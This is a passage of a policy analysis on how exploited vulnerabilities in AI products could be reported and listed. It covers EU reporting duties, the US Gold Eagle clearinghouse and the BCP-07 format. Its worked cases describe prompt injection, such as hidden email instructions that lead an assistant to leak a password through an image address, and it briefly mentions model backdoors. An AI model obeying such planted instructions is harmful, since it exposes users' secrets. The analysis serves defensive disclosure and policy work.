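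These are good reasons to accept a wide range of reports, but weaker reasons to show them all in one undivided list. The AI Incident Database could be broad and still useful to a security team if every entry recorded whether there was evidence of an attacker, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Somebody would have to go through more than 1,300 existing incidents to add this, and the answer for many of them would be "unknown".

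## Who would supply the evidence: European duties and US voluntary sharing

The AI registers list many flaws but contain little evidence of attacks, because the companies that make or run AI products hold most of it. Since 11 September 2026 the European Union has required makers of digital products to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. The US government mostly invites companies to share what they know, and its newest scheme mainly covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

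### What a manufacturer has to report in Europe

The duty to report exploited flaws comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of the act applies from December 2027, but the reporting duty started in September. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product. Makers do not have to report a flaw if they knew before September that attackers were exploiting it, so Anyscale would not have to report the disputed Ray flaw.

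Under the act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the act, discusses this term alongside the American "known exploited". The two are close, but CISA also accepts evidence of failed attempts, which the European definition does not mention. Honeypots are a doubtful case, because the owner of a decoy wants people to attack it. Sysdig's records from its Langflow decoys probably helped to get the Langflow flaw onto CISA's list, but they might not have obliged a maker to report it in Europe.

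Suppose a company sells an AI coding tool that customers install, and criminals hide instructions in shared code that make the tool send them passwords. If the company's staff become reasonably certain of this at ten on a Monday morning, the company must send an early warning by ten on Tuesday. The warning needs little more than the company's name, the product and the EU countries where the product is available. By ten on Thursday the company must describe the flaw and the attack in general terms and say what users can do. A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, and on the attackers if the company knows anything about them, is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available.

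According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the European Commission's guidance says the reporting clock starts when an initial assessment establishes with "sufficient degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the product, even if the company has not finished investigating. Companies must immediately assess every signal, whether from customers, researchers, the press or their own monitoring. But a company that never searches its logs for hijacked assistants will get few signals, and the reporting duty alone does not require it to search.

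The act also requires reports of severe incidents, such as an intruder planting malicious code in a product's updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notification.

Makers report through one website, the Single Reporting Platform. Each report normally goes to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the maker has its main European base. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available and gives the authorities that enforce the act the information they need. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that makers with no European base must also report if they sell in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their European business from Dublin, so the Irish team might receive a large part of the evidence about attacks on AI assistants.

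The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves, although it can leave out details that would help other attackers. If it is slow to do so, the national team may tell them instead. If an assistant is hijacked, this warning could be more useful than any public list, because the customer learns that it should check its own mailbox.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide revenue. The act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. It also exempts open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software without selling it, from all fines. Many makers of AI tools are small or publish their software free, so the threat of fines is weakest for them.

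### What becomes public, and how reporting has begun

The reports are confidential. Once a fix or other measure is available, ENISA adds the flaw to the European vulnerability database, but only if the flaw is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. Mandatory reports could make the EU's own short list of exploited vulnerabilities much longer, but a manufacturer can keep its flaw out of the database by refusing consent, even after fixing it.

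National teams may inform the public about a severe incident, after consulting the manufacturer, if people need to know to limit the damage. ENISA must also send a report on trends to a group of national governments every two years, with the first due by September 2028. These reports could show how often attackers exploit AI products, if ENISA counts them separately, but they would come far too late to help anyone decide what to patch.

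National teams can delay passing on a report when spreading it would be dangerous. In the most sensitive cases, such as a threat to a country's essential interests, even ENISA gets only a summary at first. The act gives extra protection to information about flaws with no remedy, which should be shared only with those who need it. Many weaknesses in AI models have no complete remedy, so reports about them may be shared less widely than reports about flaws in ordinary software.

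ENISA's August questions and answers list the fields on the reporting form. The CVE number is optional, so a maker can report an AI flaw without one, though CISA's rules would keep such a flaw out of its catalogue. The form has no fields for the model behind a product, the model's version, or logs. The authorities therefore get the maker's word that an attack happened, which is good evidence because a company has little reason to invent attacks on its own product. They do not get material that an outsider could use to check how the attack worked.

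The platform opened on 11 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Large companies must fill in the forms by hand because ENISA has provided no interface for sending reports automatically. ENISA planned to add voluntary reporting only after the launch. Its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade on 4 November but gives no count of reports. Nearly three months after the launch, outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports the duty has produced or whether any concern AI.

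Voluntary reports could eventually matter for flaws like Ray's. Anyone may notify a national team or ENISA of a flaw. If an outsider reports that attackers are exploiting it, the team must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. The manufacturer could not then easily claim that it was unaware, and its 24-hour reporting deadline would start running if the evidence is reliable. It might still argue that its product works as designed, but the act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a threat can exploit, with no exception for deliberate design choices.

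### Which AI products the act covers

The act covers programs that customers install, but generally not software that runs remotely and that customers only visit. In Addleshaw Goddard's illustration of the Commission's guidance, a phone app is a product under the act, while a web application used only through a browser normally is not.

Most AI assistants are both. The act also covers "remote data processing", meaning computing done at a distance that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A chatbot's phone app cannot work without the model on the company's servers, so those servers count as part of the app. The act does not cover the same servers when they serve someone using a browser. The table applies these rules to some typical AI products, and the less certain answers are inferences from the act and the guidance.

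| Product | Must its maker report an exploited flaw? |
|---|---|
| Paid AI program installed on a customer's server | yes |
| Free open-source AI program with a steward | from December 2027 |
| Chatbot's phone app, with the servers behind it | yes |
| The same chatbot, offered only in a browser | generally no |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot inside an installed copy of Outlook | probably |
| Model that other companies' products call over the internet | generally no |

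Some hosted assistants may therefore be covered by the European reporting duty. If criminals exploited a flaw like EchoLeak today through the installed version of Outlook, Microsoft would probably have to report it within a day and warn the customers affected, though it could argue that Copilot is a separate service that Outlook merely displays. An assistant that exists only on a website would fairly clearly fall outside the duty.

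The last row matters because many AI products use another company's model. The maker of a coding tool must report an exploited flaw in the tool, but the act does not cover cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility, such as a model rented from another company. The model's provider would have no duty under this law for that use, even though it has the best record of what the model read and did.

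Free software is the other large gap, and it includes much of the AI software that attackers are known to exploit. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that free software does not count as on the market just because people can download it. The full rules apply if its maker charges for it, and can apply if the maker uses it to make money from other services. A company that offers free and paid editions of a program has only a steward's duties for the free one. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in a product's development, but Markovic says this duty starts in December 2027. Whether exploited vulnerabilities in Langflow, LiteLLM or Ray must be reported now therefore depends on how each maker earns money.

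European reporting duties partly cover free components inside commercial products. If a commercial product contains LiteLLM and attackers exploit LiteLLM through that product, its maker must report the attack. If attackers have exploited LiteLLM only elsewhere, reporting is voluntary. Such reports could show which products contain a vulnerable component, but at present that information would go to the authorities and affected customers, not to everyone who owns such a product.

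A hosted service outside the act can still have reporting duties. NIS2, another EU law, requires medium-sized and larger companies that run cloud services to report significant incidents. Data protection law may also require a provider to report a theft of personal data. Under both laws, the duty to report depends on the damage an incident does, so a provider can comply without naming the flaw or technique the attacker used.

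### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires reports only after harm. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must tell national authorities about serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

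The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first applies to uses that the act itself lists, such as hiring, and the second to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The incident-reporting duty depends on the high-risk category, so in effect it is postponed to the same dates.

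Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

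Few prompt injections would be reportable under these rules. The recruiters' agent that a job applicant hijacked with hidden text will count as high-risk from December 2027 if it also filters candidates, and its leak of colleagues' salaries might then be a reportable breach of data protection rights. The same attack on an office assistant with no such role would normally not be reportable under the high-risk rules, although a list's editor would learn just as much from it. The rules also require a report when a high-risk system injures someone through an ordinary mistake, without any attack.

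The two acts overlap for an AI product that a customer installs. Orrick says the Commission may publish guidance on how they fit together. Until it does, a company may have to report one attack twice, as an exploited flaw and as a harmful incident, to different authorities and on different deadlines.

### The American sharing centre

The US government proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Such centres already exist for banks, hospitals and other industries. Their members, mostly private companies, warn each other about attacks, usually in confidence. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead the new centre, working with the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the White House's National Cyber Director, and would share intelligence on threats to AI security with critical infrastructure. The plan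 also recommended that federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know about through the existing channels for other software.

The proposal therefore covered flaws and attacks in AI systems themselves. A centre on the usual model would still be a poor source for a public list, because members share warnings freely on the understanding that these stay within the group. AI companies already have a small arrangement of this kind. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information on vulnerabilities and threats with one another.

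### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, required the Treasury to set up a different body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that AI companies and critical infrastructure operators may choose to join. The order does not mention the sharing centre. The clearinghouse must coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities to avoid duplicated work, confirm that the flaws are real, and help decide which patches come first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for forming it. The White House (2026) announced it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

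Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for AI cyber threats. The order puts the Treasury in charge and requires it to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) also names the Treasury as manager, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how the scheme would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

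CISA's existing disclosure service does much of the report handling. In August CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, the platform where researchers and software makers work out how to fix and announce a flaw. Carnegie Mellon University had hosted VINCE since 2020. On 17 September CISA replaced that version with one it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

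The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to patch. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises overblown but saw some use for the scheme in helping organisations choose what to patch.

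The "AI" in the clearinghouse's name refers mainly to the tools that find the flaws. CyberScoop says the clearinghouse aims to fix vulnerabilities found by AI tools before attackers discover and use them, and a White House official said that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do some of the searching. The order doesn't exclude flaws in AI software, so if an AI tool found another missing login check in Langflow, Gold Eagle could treat it like a flaw in a web server. But prompt injection and jailbreaks are not obviously "software vulnerabilities" with patches to distribute, and the order gives no instructions about them.

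The more serious limit for an exploited list is that Gold Eagle collects flaws before anyone has attacked them. If its reports resemble the AI-discovered flaws that VulnCheck tracked, about one in 75 would belong on an exploited list, and evidence of the attack would still have to come from elsewhere. CyberScoop also quotes Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, who thinks existing channels could probably be copied for some AI threats but other threats may be fundamentally different.

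The order's other requirements are closer to what a known-exploited vulnerability list usually does. It required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days, and eight days later CISA published the one that replaced its fixed patching deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to consider whether to take part in the clearinghouse's information sharing. An AI company with evidence of attacks on its own assistant can reasonably ask what it would gain by taking part.

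### Rebuilding the vulnerability database

In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database, four months after it stopped trying to analyse every record. Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek replied for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology and for the Software Safety Institute. Their paper, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, argues that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem.

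The outcome matters for AI tools outside NIST's priority categories, whose flaws can now wait indefinitely for analysis. More staff or better automation would shorten the wait, but the database would still depend on CISA for evidence of exploitation. A redesign would help a list of exploited vulnerabilities mainly if it made records of AI products more precise, for instance by giving a hosted service's dates or naming the model behind a product.

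### Who could maintain a list

Companies must be willing or obliged to supply evidence, and somebody must then edit and publish it. The same body need not do both.

| Possible maintainer | What it has | What readers would doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | power to compel, to protect reporters and to set deadlines | whether politics or spying affects what it publishes |
| AI company | logs of attacks on its own models | whether it reports its own failures |
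| Security company | sensors and staff who can test exploits | whether it exaggerates the danger it sells protection from |
| Non-profit | no product to defend | whether it can pay for checking, and for how long |

Governments' clearest advantage is that they can limit liability by law. A company that admits to an attack gives its customers a reason to sue. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the "mere act" of notifying does not increase a company's liability, but a customer could still sue over the flaw itself. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies that share certain technical signs of attack, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its first renewals lasted only months. Mondaq lists liability and confidentiality among the things companies should consider before joining Gold Eagle.

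AI companies face a further difficulty because the proof of an attack is in their customers' prompts, which may contain private details. The European form avoids this by asking for a description, not logs, but the editor of a public list would need to see more to verify an attack. The provider could remove the private details or let the editor inspect the record without copying it, but either would take work that no law currently requires.

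Governments have their own reasons to keep flaws secret. In October 2023 more than fifty security specialists signed an open letter against the draft European duty, warning that a store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers and that governments might use the reports for spying. The final act kept the 24-hour deadline but added the safeguards on sharing reports. The American clearinghouse also raises the worry about spying, because the order names the NSA as an adviser, and the NSA gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign systems. China is a more extreme example, since a centre under its Ministry of State Security runs one of the country's AI vulnerability databases.

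The specialists' first objection is weaker for an exploited flaw than for a newly discovered one, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. A report may still help a second attacker who would never have found it alone, but publishing only after a fix avoids most of this danger. A weakness in a model may never be completely fixed, so the editor would have to decide case by case whether the warning is worth the help it gives attackers.

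An AI company could publish quickly and accurately about its own products, and at least one large provider, Microsoft, has published some numbered flaws in Copilot. But a company that edited a shared list would also have to decide whether a rival's incident met the standard, which would be a conflict of interest. An industry group would have the same conflict, spread among its members, and all of them would benefit from a strict definition of exploitation.

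Security companies already run the most complete public lists for ordinary software. They can publish without a maker's consent, and competition pushes them to publish early. VulnCheck gives one list away and sells more detailed intelligence, so the free list will last only as long as it is good for business. The firms also have an interest in high counts, as the disputes over AI totals show. Most importantly, their sensors cannot record attacks inside a hosted assistant such as Copilot.

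Non-profits have the least to gain from a particular result, but checking evidence takes paid staff, and several of the non-profits in this field depend on a few sponsors. The Shadowserver Foundation, whose honeypots supply one of the exploited lists, had to appeal for money in 2020 when Cisco, its main sponsor, withdrew. The most willing sponsors of an AI register might be AI companies, which would bring back the conflict of interest that choosing a non-profit was supposed to avoid.

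Government funding can also lapse. In April 2025 CISA extended the US contract that pays MITRE to run the CVE programme only hours before it was due to expire. CISA now pays for the CVE programme, edits the exploited list and hosts the disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon used to run, so one budget cut or policy change there could damage all three. European institutions have reduced their dependence on CISA by setting up their own databases, though most entries still build on CVE records.

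A European reporting duty and a publisher outside government would cover more of these weaknesses than either would alone. The duty brings in evidence that sensors cannot record, and the publisher has no intelligence service to protect. The present act makes it hard to combine the two, because reports become public only if the manufacturer agrees. A company that has reported an attack to Irish or French authorities may publish its own account, but has little commercial reason to.

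## How an AI-specific list could be built

An AI-specific exploited list could use BCP-07 (Best Current Practice 7), an existing file format for exploited lists in general. GCVE (2026), the European project whose database republishes CISA's entries, issued the latest draft, version 3.2, on 26 October. Formats for AI incidents are a worse starting point. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the OECD's common reporting format has 29 fields for describing harm done by AI, none of which concerns the attacker.

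### Claims with a name attached

CISA's catalogue lists exploited vulnerabilities but does not include who saw the attacks. A BCP-07 entry, by contrast, records one party's claim, made at a stated time, that attackers have exploited a vulnerability. GCVE calls such entries "assertions, not ground truth". An organisation that disagrees can publish its own claim about the same vulnerability, and GCVE leaves readers to decide which publishers to trust.

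Every entry must have an identifier and a status. The identifier can be a CVE number, a GitHub advisory ID, a number from GCVE's own scheme or an identifier from any other source. The format has no dedicated fields for the maker and product, though a publisher can mention them in the notes or the evidence details. GCVE prefers to keep them in the vulnerability's own record, so that the description of the flaw stays the same when claims about attacks change.

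This removes one obstacle for AI flaws, since CISA cannot list a flaw without a CVE number, but somebody still has to issue an identifier. GCVE registers organisations that may issue their own numbers, and GCVE (2026) reports that seven joined between June and August. One of them, CI-ISAC Australia, helps organisations share information about threats, so an American AI sharing centre could presumably register too.

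The publisher names the source of each piece of evidence and can say what type it is. The types include incident response, telemetry, honeypots, statements by the maker and research reports. The publisher can then choose one or more of five signals, which state what the evidence shows:

| Signal | What somebody observed | Normally enough for an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass scanning | a search for vulnerable systems | no |
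| Weaponised exploit available | working attack code | no |
| Attempts in the wild | an attack aimed at this vulnerability | yes |
| Successful exploitation | an attack that took effect, possibly on a decoy | yes |
| Confirmed compromise | an attack that compromised a real system | yes |

CISA counts a break-in to a honeypot as attempted exploitation. Under BCP-07, the publisher can call it successful exploitation but cannot describe it as the compromise of a real victim.

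Each piece of evidence can also have a confidence score from 0 to 1. A single anonymous post rates about 0.1, credible evidence that still has other explanations rates 0.5, and forensic work that confirms how the attacker got in rates 0.8. A score of 1 requires practical proof, such as a complete record of the attack traffic. The score applies only to the stated signal, so a publisher can be 0.9 sure that someone tried an attack without knowing whether it worked.

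A separate, optional severity score records the harm shown by the evidence. Publishers may not copy it from CVSS or raise it merely because there were many attempts. In GCVE's example, the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots recorded 870 connections aimed at a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.2. The entry gets a confidence of 0.6 for attempts and no severity score. The same rule would stop an editor from calling a web page a critical attack just because it contains the words "delete your database".

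The status can be confirmed, suspected, disputed, historical, unknown or withdrawn. "Disputed" means the claim of exploitation is contested. "Withdrawn" means the publisher has retracted its claim. A withdrawn entry should stay online, marked as no longer exploited, so that anyone who copied it can see that it was withdrawn.

These scores are only as reliable as the information behind them, as GCVE's own sample of a converted CISA entry shows. CISA added the flaw, in Zyxel network equipment, to its catalogue the day the catalogue opened. The converted entry gives that day as the date an attack was first seen, and describes the evidence as successful exploitation with a confidence of 0.8. CISA published none of these details, and its rules would have allowed it to list the flaw on the basis of failed attempts alone. A similar conversion probably explains why GCVE's copy of a Langflow entry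 dates the first attack a week too late.

GCVE (2026) also keeps a directory of exploited lists, which it formalised on 1 September. Any organisation can announce a list there by giving a stable identifier and a web address. The list can be in BCP-07 or in the organisation's own format, which other people can convert. At that point the directory held lists from CISA, CIRCL, ENISA, Shadowserver and Previdian. GCVE does not vouch for their contents. In May 2026, GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* showed 1,606 entries from CISA but only 13 from CIRCL and 26 from ENISA, so an AI list with thirty entries would not be unusually short.

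### Three entries

CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that Sysdig's decoys recorded within a day of its disclosure, is easy to describe in this format:

> Exploitation of CVE-2026-33017 is confirmed and was first seen on 18 March 2026. The evidence is successful exploitation of Sysdig's honeypots, with a confidence of 0.7. An attacker can run code without logging in. The recommended steps are to update to version 1.9.0 or later, then replace the passwords and keys stored on the server.

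Raising the confidence because CISA also lists the vulnerability would probably count the same observation twice, since CISA's annotations cite Sysdig's report.

The advice is in the notes because BCP-07 has no dedicated field for what the reader should do. GCVE's sample of a CISA entry also puts the required action and its deadline there. The omission is odd in a format meant for setting priorities, although the CVE record usually lists the fixed version.

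The Ray flaw, which CISA has not listed, is hardly more difficult:

> Exploitation of CVE-2023-48022 is confirmed. It was first seen on 21 February 2024 and last seen on 25 December 2025. Oligo found attackers' commands on victims' clusters, which is evidence of confirmed compromise (confidence 0.8). Shadowserver's honeypots recorded attempts (confidence 0.6). The entry applies where untrusted machines can reach Ray's dashboard. Operators can restrict access, switch on the optional login, and look for planted keys and scheduled tasks. Ray's maker disputes that this is a vulnerability.

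The entry can remain confirmed. "Disputed" would be the wrong status because Anyscale denies that the missing login is a flaw but does not deny that attackers broke into clusters. GCVE covers cases where an observer has strong evidence of attacks while the maker disputes the vulnerability itself. The maker's objection belongs with the CVE record, which already has a "disputed" tag.

Suppose an accountant asks a hosted assistant to summarise the week's email. One message contains hidden instructions, and the assistant sends out a password from the mailbox by putting it in an image's web address. A stranger logs in with the password the next morning. The firm finds the email with the instructions, but the assistant's provider has not yet commented.

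> This vulnerability has no identifier, and its exploitation is suspected. It was first seen on 2 March 2026, when the email arrived. The evidence is the firm's own investigation of an attempt in the wild, with a confidence of 0.5. The assistant is hosted, its version is unknown, and no fix is known.

This entry is invalid because it lacks the identifier the format requires. A numbering authority could assign one, but its record would barely describe the product because the firm does not know which version it was using.

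Other fields can be filled in, but the answers are of no use. The format has fields for whether an attacker can run code, needs a login or needs local access, and the answer to all three is no. The theft was possible because the assistant could read private mail and send data out, and the format has no field for either. The options for exposure are "internet-facing", "internal", "vpn-accessible" and "unknown", none of which describes an assistant that runs on a provider's servers and reads a customer's mailbox.

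The evidence is weak for a different reason. The email proves an attempt, and the stranger's login suggests it worked, but the password could have leaked another way. A publisher may claim a confirmed compromise only if the evidence ties it to the vulnerability. The provider's record of what the model read and did could show whether the vulnerability was the cause, and a better format could not replace that record.

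### What an entry for a hijacked assistant needs

Publishers could add the missing facts without waiting for GCVE to change the format. GCVE's schema forbids unknown fields almost everywhere, but it allows any field in the details of each piece of evidence. Publishers would have to agree on names for the new fields, or other people's software would ignore them. Six additions would make the accountant's case usable.

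An entry should identify the model and the exact date it received the attacker's text. If the provider does not show customers a version number, it can use the date to work out the version. Longpre and colleagues found that developers also need to know how the user accessed the model.

The entry should also list the tools that the assistant could use, because the same hidden sentence is harmless to an assistant that can only summarise and dangerous to one that can send email. An editor can't expect to find this information in published accounts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of attacks on AI agents, failures by agents and demonstrations by researchers. Its field for tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487. For 390 of the records, the sources gave no information on whether any safeguard had held.

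An AI-specific list needs separate fields for whether an attack worked and whether it caused harm. Kumar and colleagues count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. They therefore class EchoLeak as demonstrated, although the title of Reddy and Gujral's case study calls it a "real-world" exploit.

The remaining additions are the provider's fix, the results of replaying the attack, and a date for reviewing the entry. Entries need review because a provider can replace the model behind an assistant at any time. If the attack no longer works, the publisher can change the entry's status to "historical", which preserves the claim that attackers once used it. "Withdrawn" would wrongly suggest that the claim was a mistake.

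#### Why replay counts matter

Laboratory tests like Previdian's work well for ordinary software, where a few failed attempts in careful tests are a good reason to doubt that an attack works. A few failures are only weak evidence that an attack on a language model doesn't work, because the model's response varies from one try to the next.

Suppose that a hidden instruction works 10 per cent of the time. Each trial then fails with probability 0.9, and the chance that 20 independent trials all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 per cent. Roughly one careful tester in eight would conclude that a working attack does not work. The risk grows quickly as the success rate falls:

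| True success rate | Chance that all of 20 trials fail | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | 6 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

An entry marked "could not reproduce" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it also includes the number of trials. The same applies to fixes. If a provider tests its fix 20 times and every attack fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

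The calculation assumes independent trials. If the assistant is set to always give the same answer to the same input, 20 repeats amount to one trial. The result may also depend on the other messages in the mailbox, so a tester should vary them.

Replays can also help to separate an attack from an ordinary mistake. The tester runs the same request with the hidden text removed. If the assistant still sends out the password, the text was not the cause. With the provider's cooperation, the accountant's entry could then include this:

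> The provider identified the model version that read the email on 2 March. The assistant could search mail, open shared files and load images. Data leaked in 6 of 50 replays, and in none of 50 replays with the hidden text removed. The attacker obtained one password and used it. The provider blocked the images on 20 March, and the attack failed in all of the next 150 replays. A review is due by 20 September.

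The 150 failures put the remaining success rate below about 2 per cent. That is more useful than "fixed", and customers can decide whether the rate is low enough.

Only the provider can do all of this, because it has the old model and perhaps the old state of the mailbox. An outsider could build a test account with fake secrets, but failures after 20 March would not show what happened on 2 March. Bieringer and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would let a provider show that its model produced a certain output without revealing the model. They add that work on combining such proofs with AI is still at an early stage.

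Until then, an editor will mostly have to accept the provider's word. Known-exploited lists already do this for some ordinary software. Dewhurst told Help Net Security that his team will list a flaw it has never seen attacked if a reputable source publishes enough evidence. This often happens when attackers have targeted only one maker's customers.

### Nobody official has proposed one

No proposal for an AI-only list of exploited vulnerabilities has official backing, and the closest proposals are for other kinds of catalogue. Fazelnia and colleagues proposed an AI counterpart to the US National Vulnerability Database that would record flaws whether or not anyone had exploited them. Palo Alto Networks wants a catalogue of AI risks, with identifiers, inside the existing CVE programme.

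The work of Bieringer and colleagues is closest in purpose to an AI-specific list, since they want reports to establish which weaknesses attackers use. But it is a position paper and does not include a design for the register. One of the researchers works at Germany's federal office for information security, though that does not mean the office supports the work.

Kumar and colleagues have come closest to an AI-specific list in practice, because their registry exists. Security companies also track AI products for their own purposes, as Expel does in *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, but Expel's evidence of exploitation is not limited to real attacks.

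The US administration's AI Action Plan recommends sharing AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on coordinating vulnerability disclosures, said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. GCVE thanks Cerkovnik and others for contributing to BCP-07, so at least one CISA official knows the format well, but CISA has not said it will adopt it.

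### Three designs compared

Someone who wanted to build a list anyway could add an AI label to existing lists, publish a separate feed in the common format, or create a new register that also covers attack techniques and models. The first four rows of the table cover questions that were easy to answer in the OpenSSH case.

| | AI label | Separate feed in BCP-07 | New register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear what has the flaw? | yes | yes for software, harder for hosted services | often not, for techniques |
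| Is there proof that attackers used it? | as much as the labelled list requires | stated for each entry | for a minority of records, to judge by the nearest example |
| Can the reader act? | usually | usually for software, seldom for hosted services | mainly developers and testers |
| Is it clear who saw the attack? | not in CISA's catalogue | yes | yes, if every record cites a source |
| Cost | low | moderate | high |
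| Duplication | none | same flaws, matched by identifier | overlaps with several registers |
| Risk of false entries | same as the labelled list | moderate | high |
| Help to attackers | none | little | most, where no fix exists |

#### A label

The easiest way to label AI vulnerabilities would be to use the weakness types that CVE records already contain. One type covers text that manipulates a language model, and it appears in CIRCL's copies of the records. Amazon assigned it to a flaw in strands-agents-tools, a set of tools for AI agents, that a crafted prompt could trigger. Amazon told users to update to version 0.8.5, and CISA's analysts found no exploitation.

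A program could apply such a label, but it would miss EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which Microsoft filed under other types. It would also miss the listed flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM, which have nothing to do with prompts. Someone would have to label those by hand, and people disagree about which flaws count as AI flaws. Of the seven flaws that CISA listed on 2 September, Callahan and eSecurity Planet each identified three as AI flaws, but not the same three.

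Naming the affected product would avoid the argument. A label identifying Starlette as a component of LiteLLM is a factual claim that can be true or false, and it would give LiteLLM's users the information they need. Outsiders might not have to wait for CISA to add the label, because GCVE is discussing a draft, BCP-11, that would let anyone propose additions to an existing CVE record. The additions would carry a separate number so readers could tell them from the original.

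Labelling existing entries in CISA's catalogue would not add new ones, though, so the Ray flaw and any attack on a hosted assistant would still be missing.

#### A separate feed

An editor with a feed could add the Ray flaw on the day the evidence convinced them. The work would be modest, as VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI software in the first half of 2026, or about one a week. SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* (2026) reports that CISA's staff have spent hours searching forums, vendors' websites and mailing lists for a patch. But if each flaw took two days to check, all 28 would take less than half of one person's time over six months. Replaying attacks on assistants would add to the workload.

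Most flaws on the list would also appear on other lists. This does little harm, since software can match them by identifier, and BCP-07 assumes that several organisations will make claims about the same flaw. Repeated evidence is more misleading, because when three lists cite the same honeypot, one source looks like three independent ones. The format has optional fields for recording where evidence originated, but these solve the problem only if publishers fill them in.

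GCVE encourages makers to publish their own lists, arguing that they are often best placed to confirm attacks on their products. This approach suits hosted assistants well. Microsoft could announce a feed in the directory, and readers would know that every claim in it was Microsoft's. No neutral editor would have to inspect Microsoft's logs or judge its competitors. The weakness is that a provider can leave its feed empty.

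A feed also needs somewhere to put weaker observations. On 31 July GCVE added BCP-12, a format for sightings. A sighting can record that somebody mentioned a vulnerability, published a proof of concept, or looked for exploitation and did not see any. An editor could record doubtful reports as sightings and reserve the exploited list for better evidence. However, a sighting has to refer to a vulnerability identifier. Most of the hidden instructions that researchers have found on web pages would not qualify, because they target AI systems in general rather than a vulnerability that has an identifier.

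#### A register of techniques and models

Only a new register could record that criminals had used the same method of hiding instructions against four providers, or that a popular model contained a backdoor. Bieringer and colleagues want such records to help developers choose which attacks to test against.

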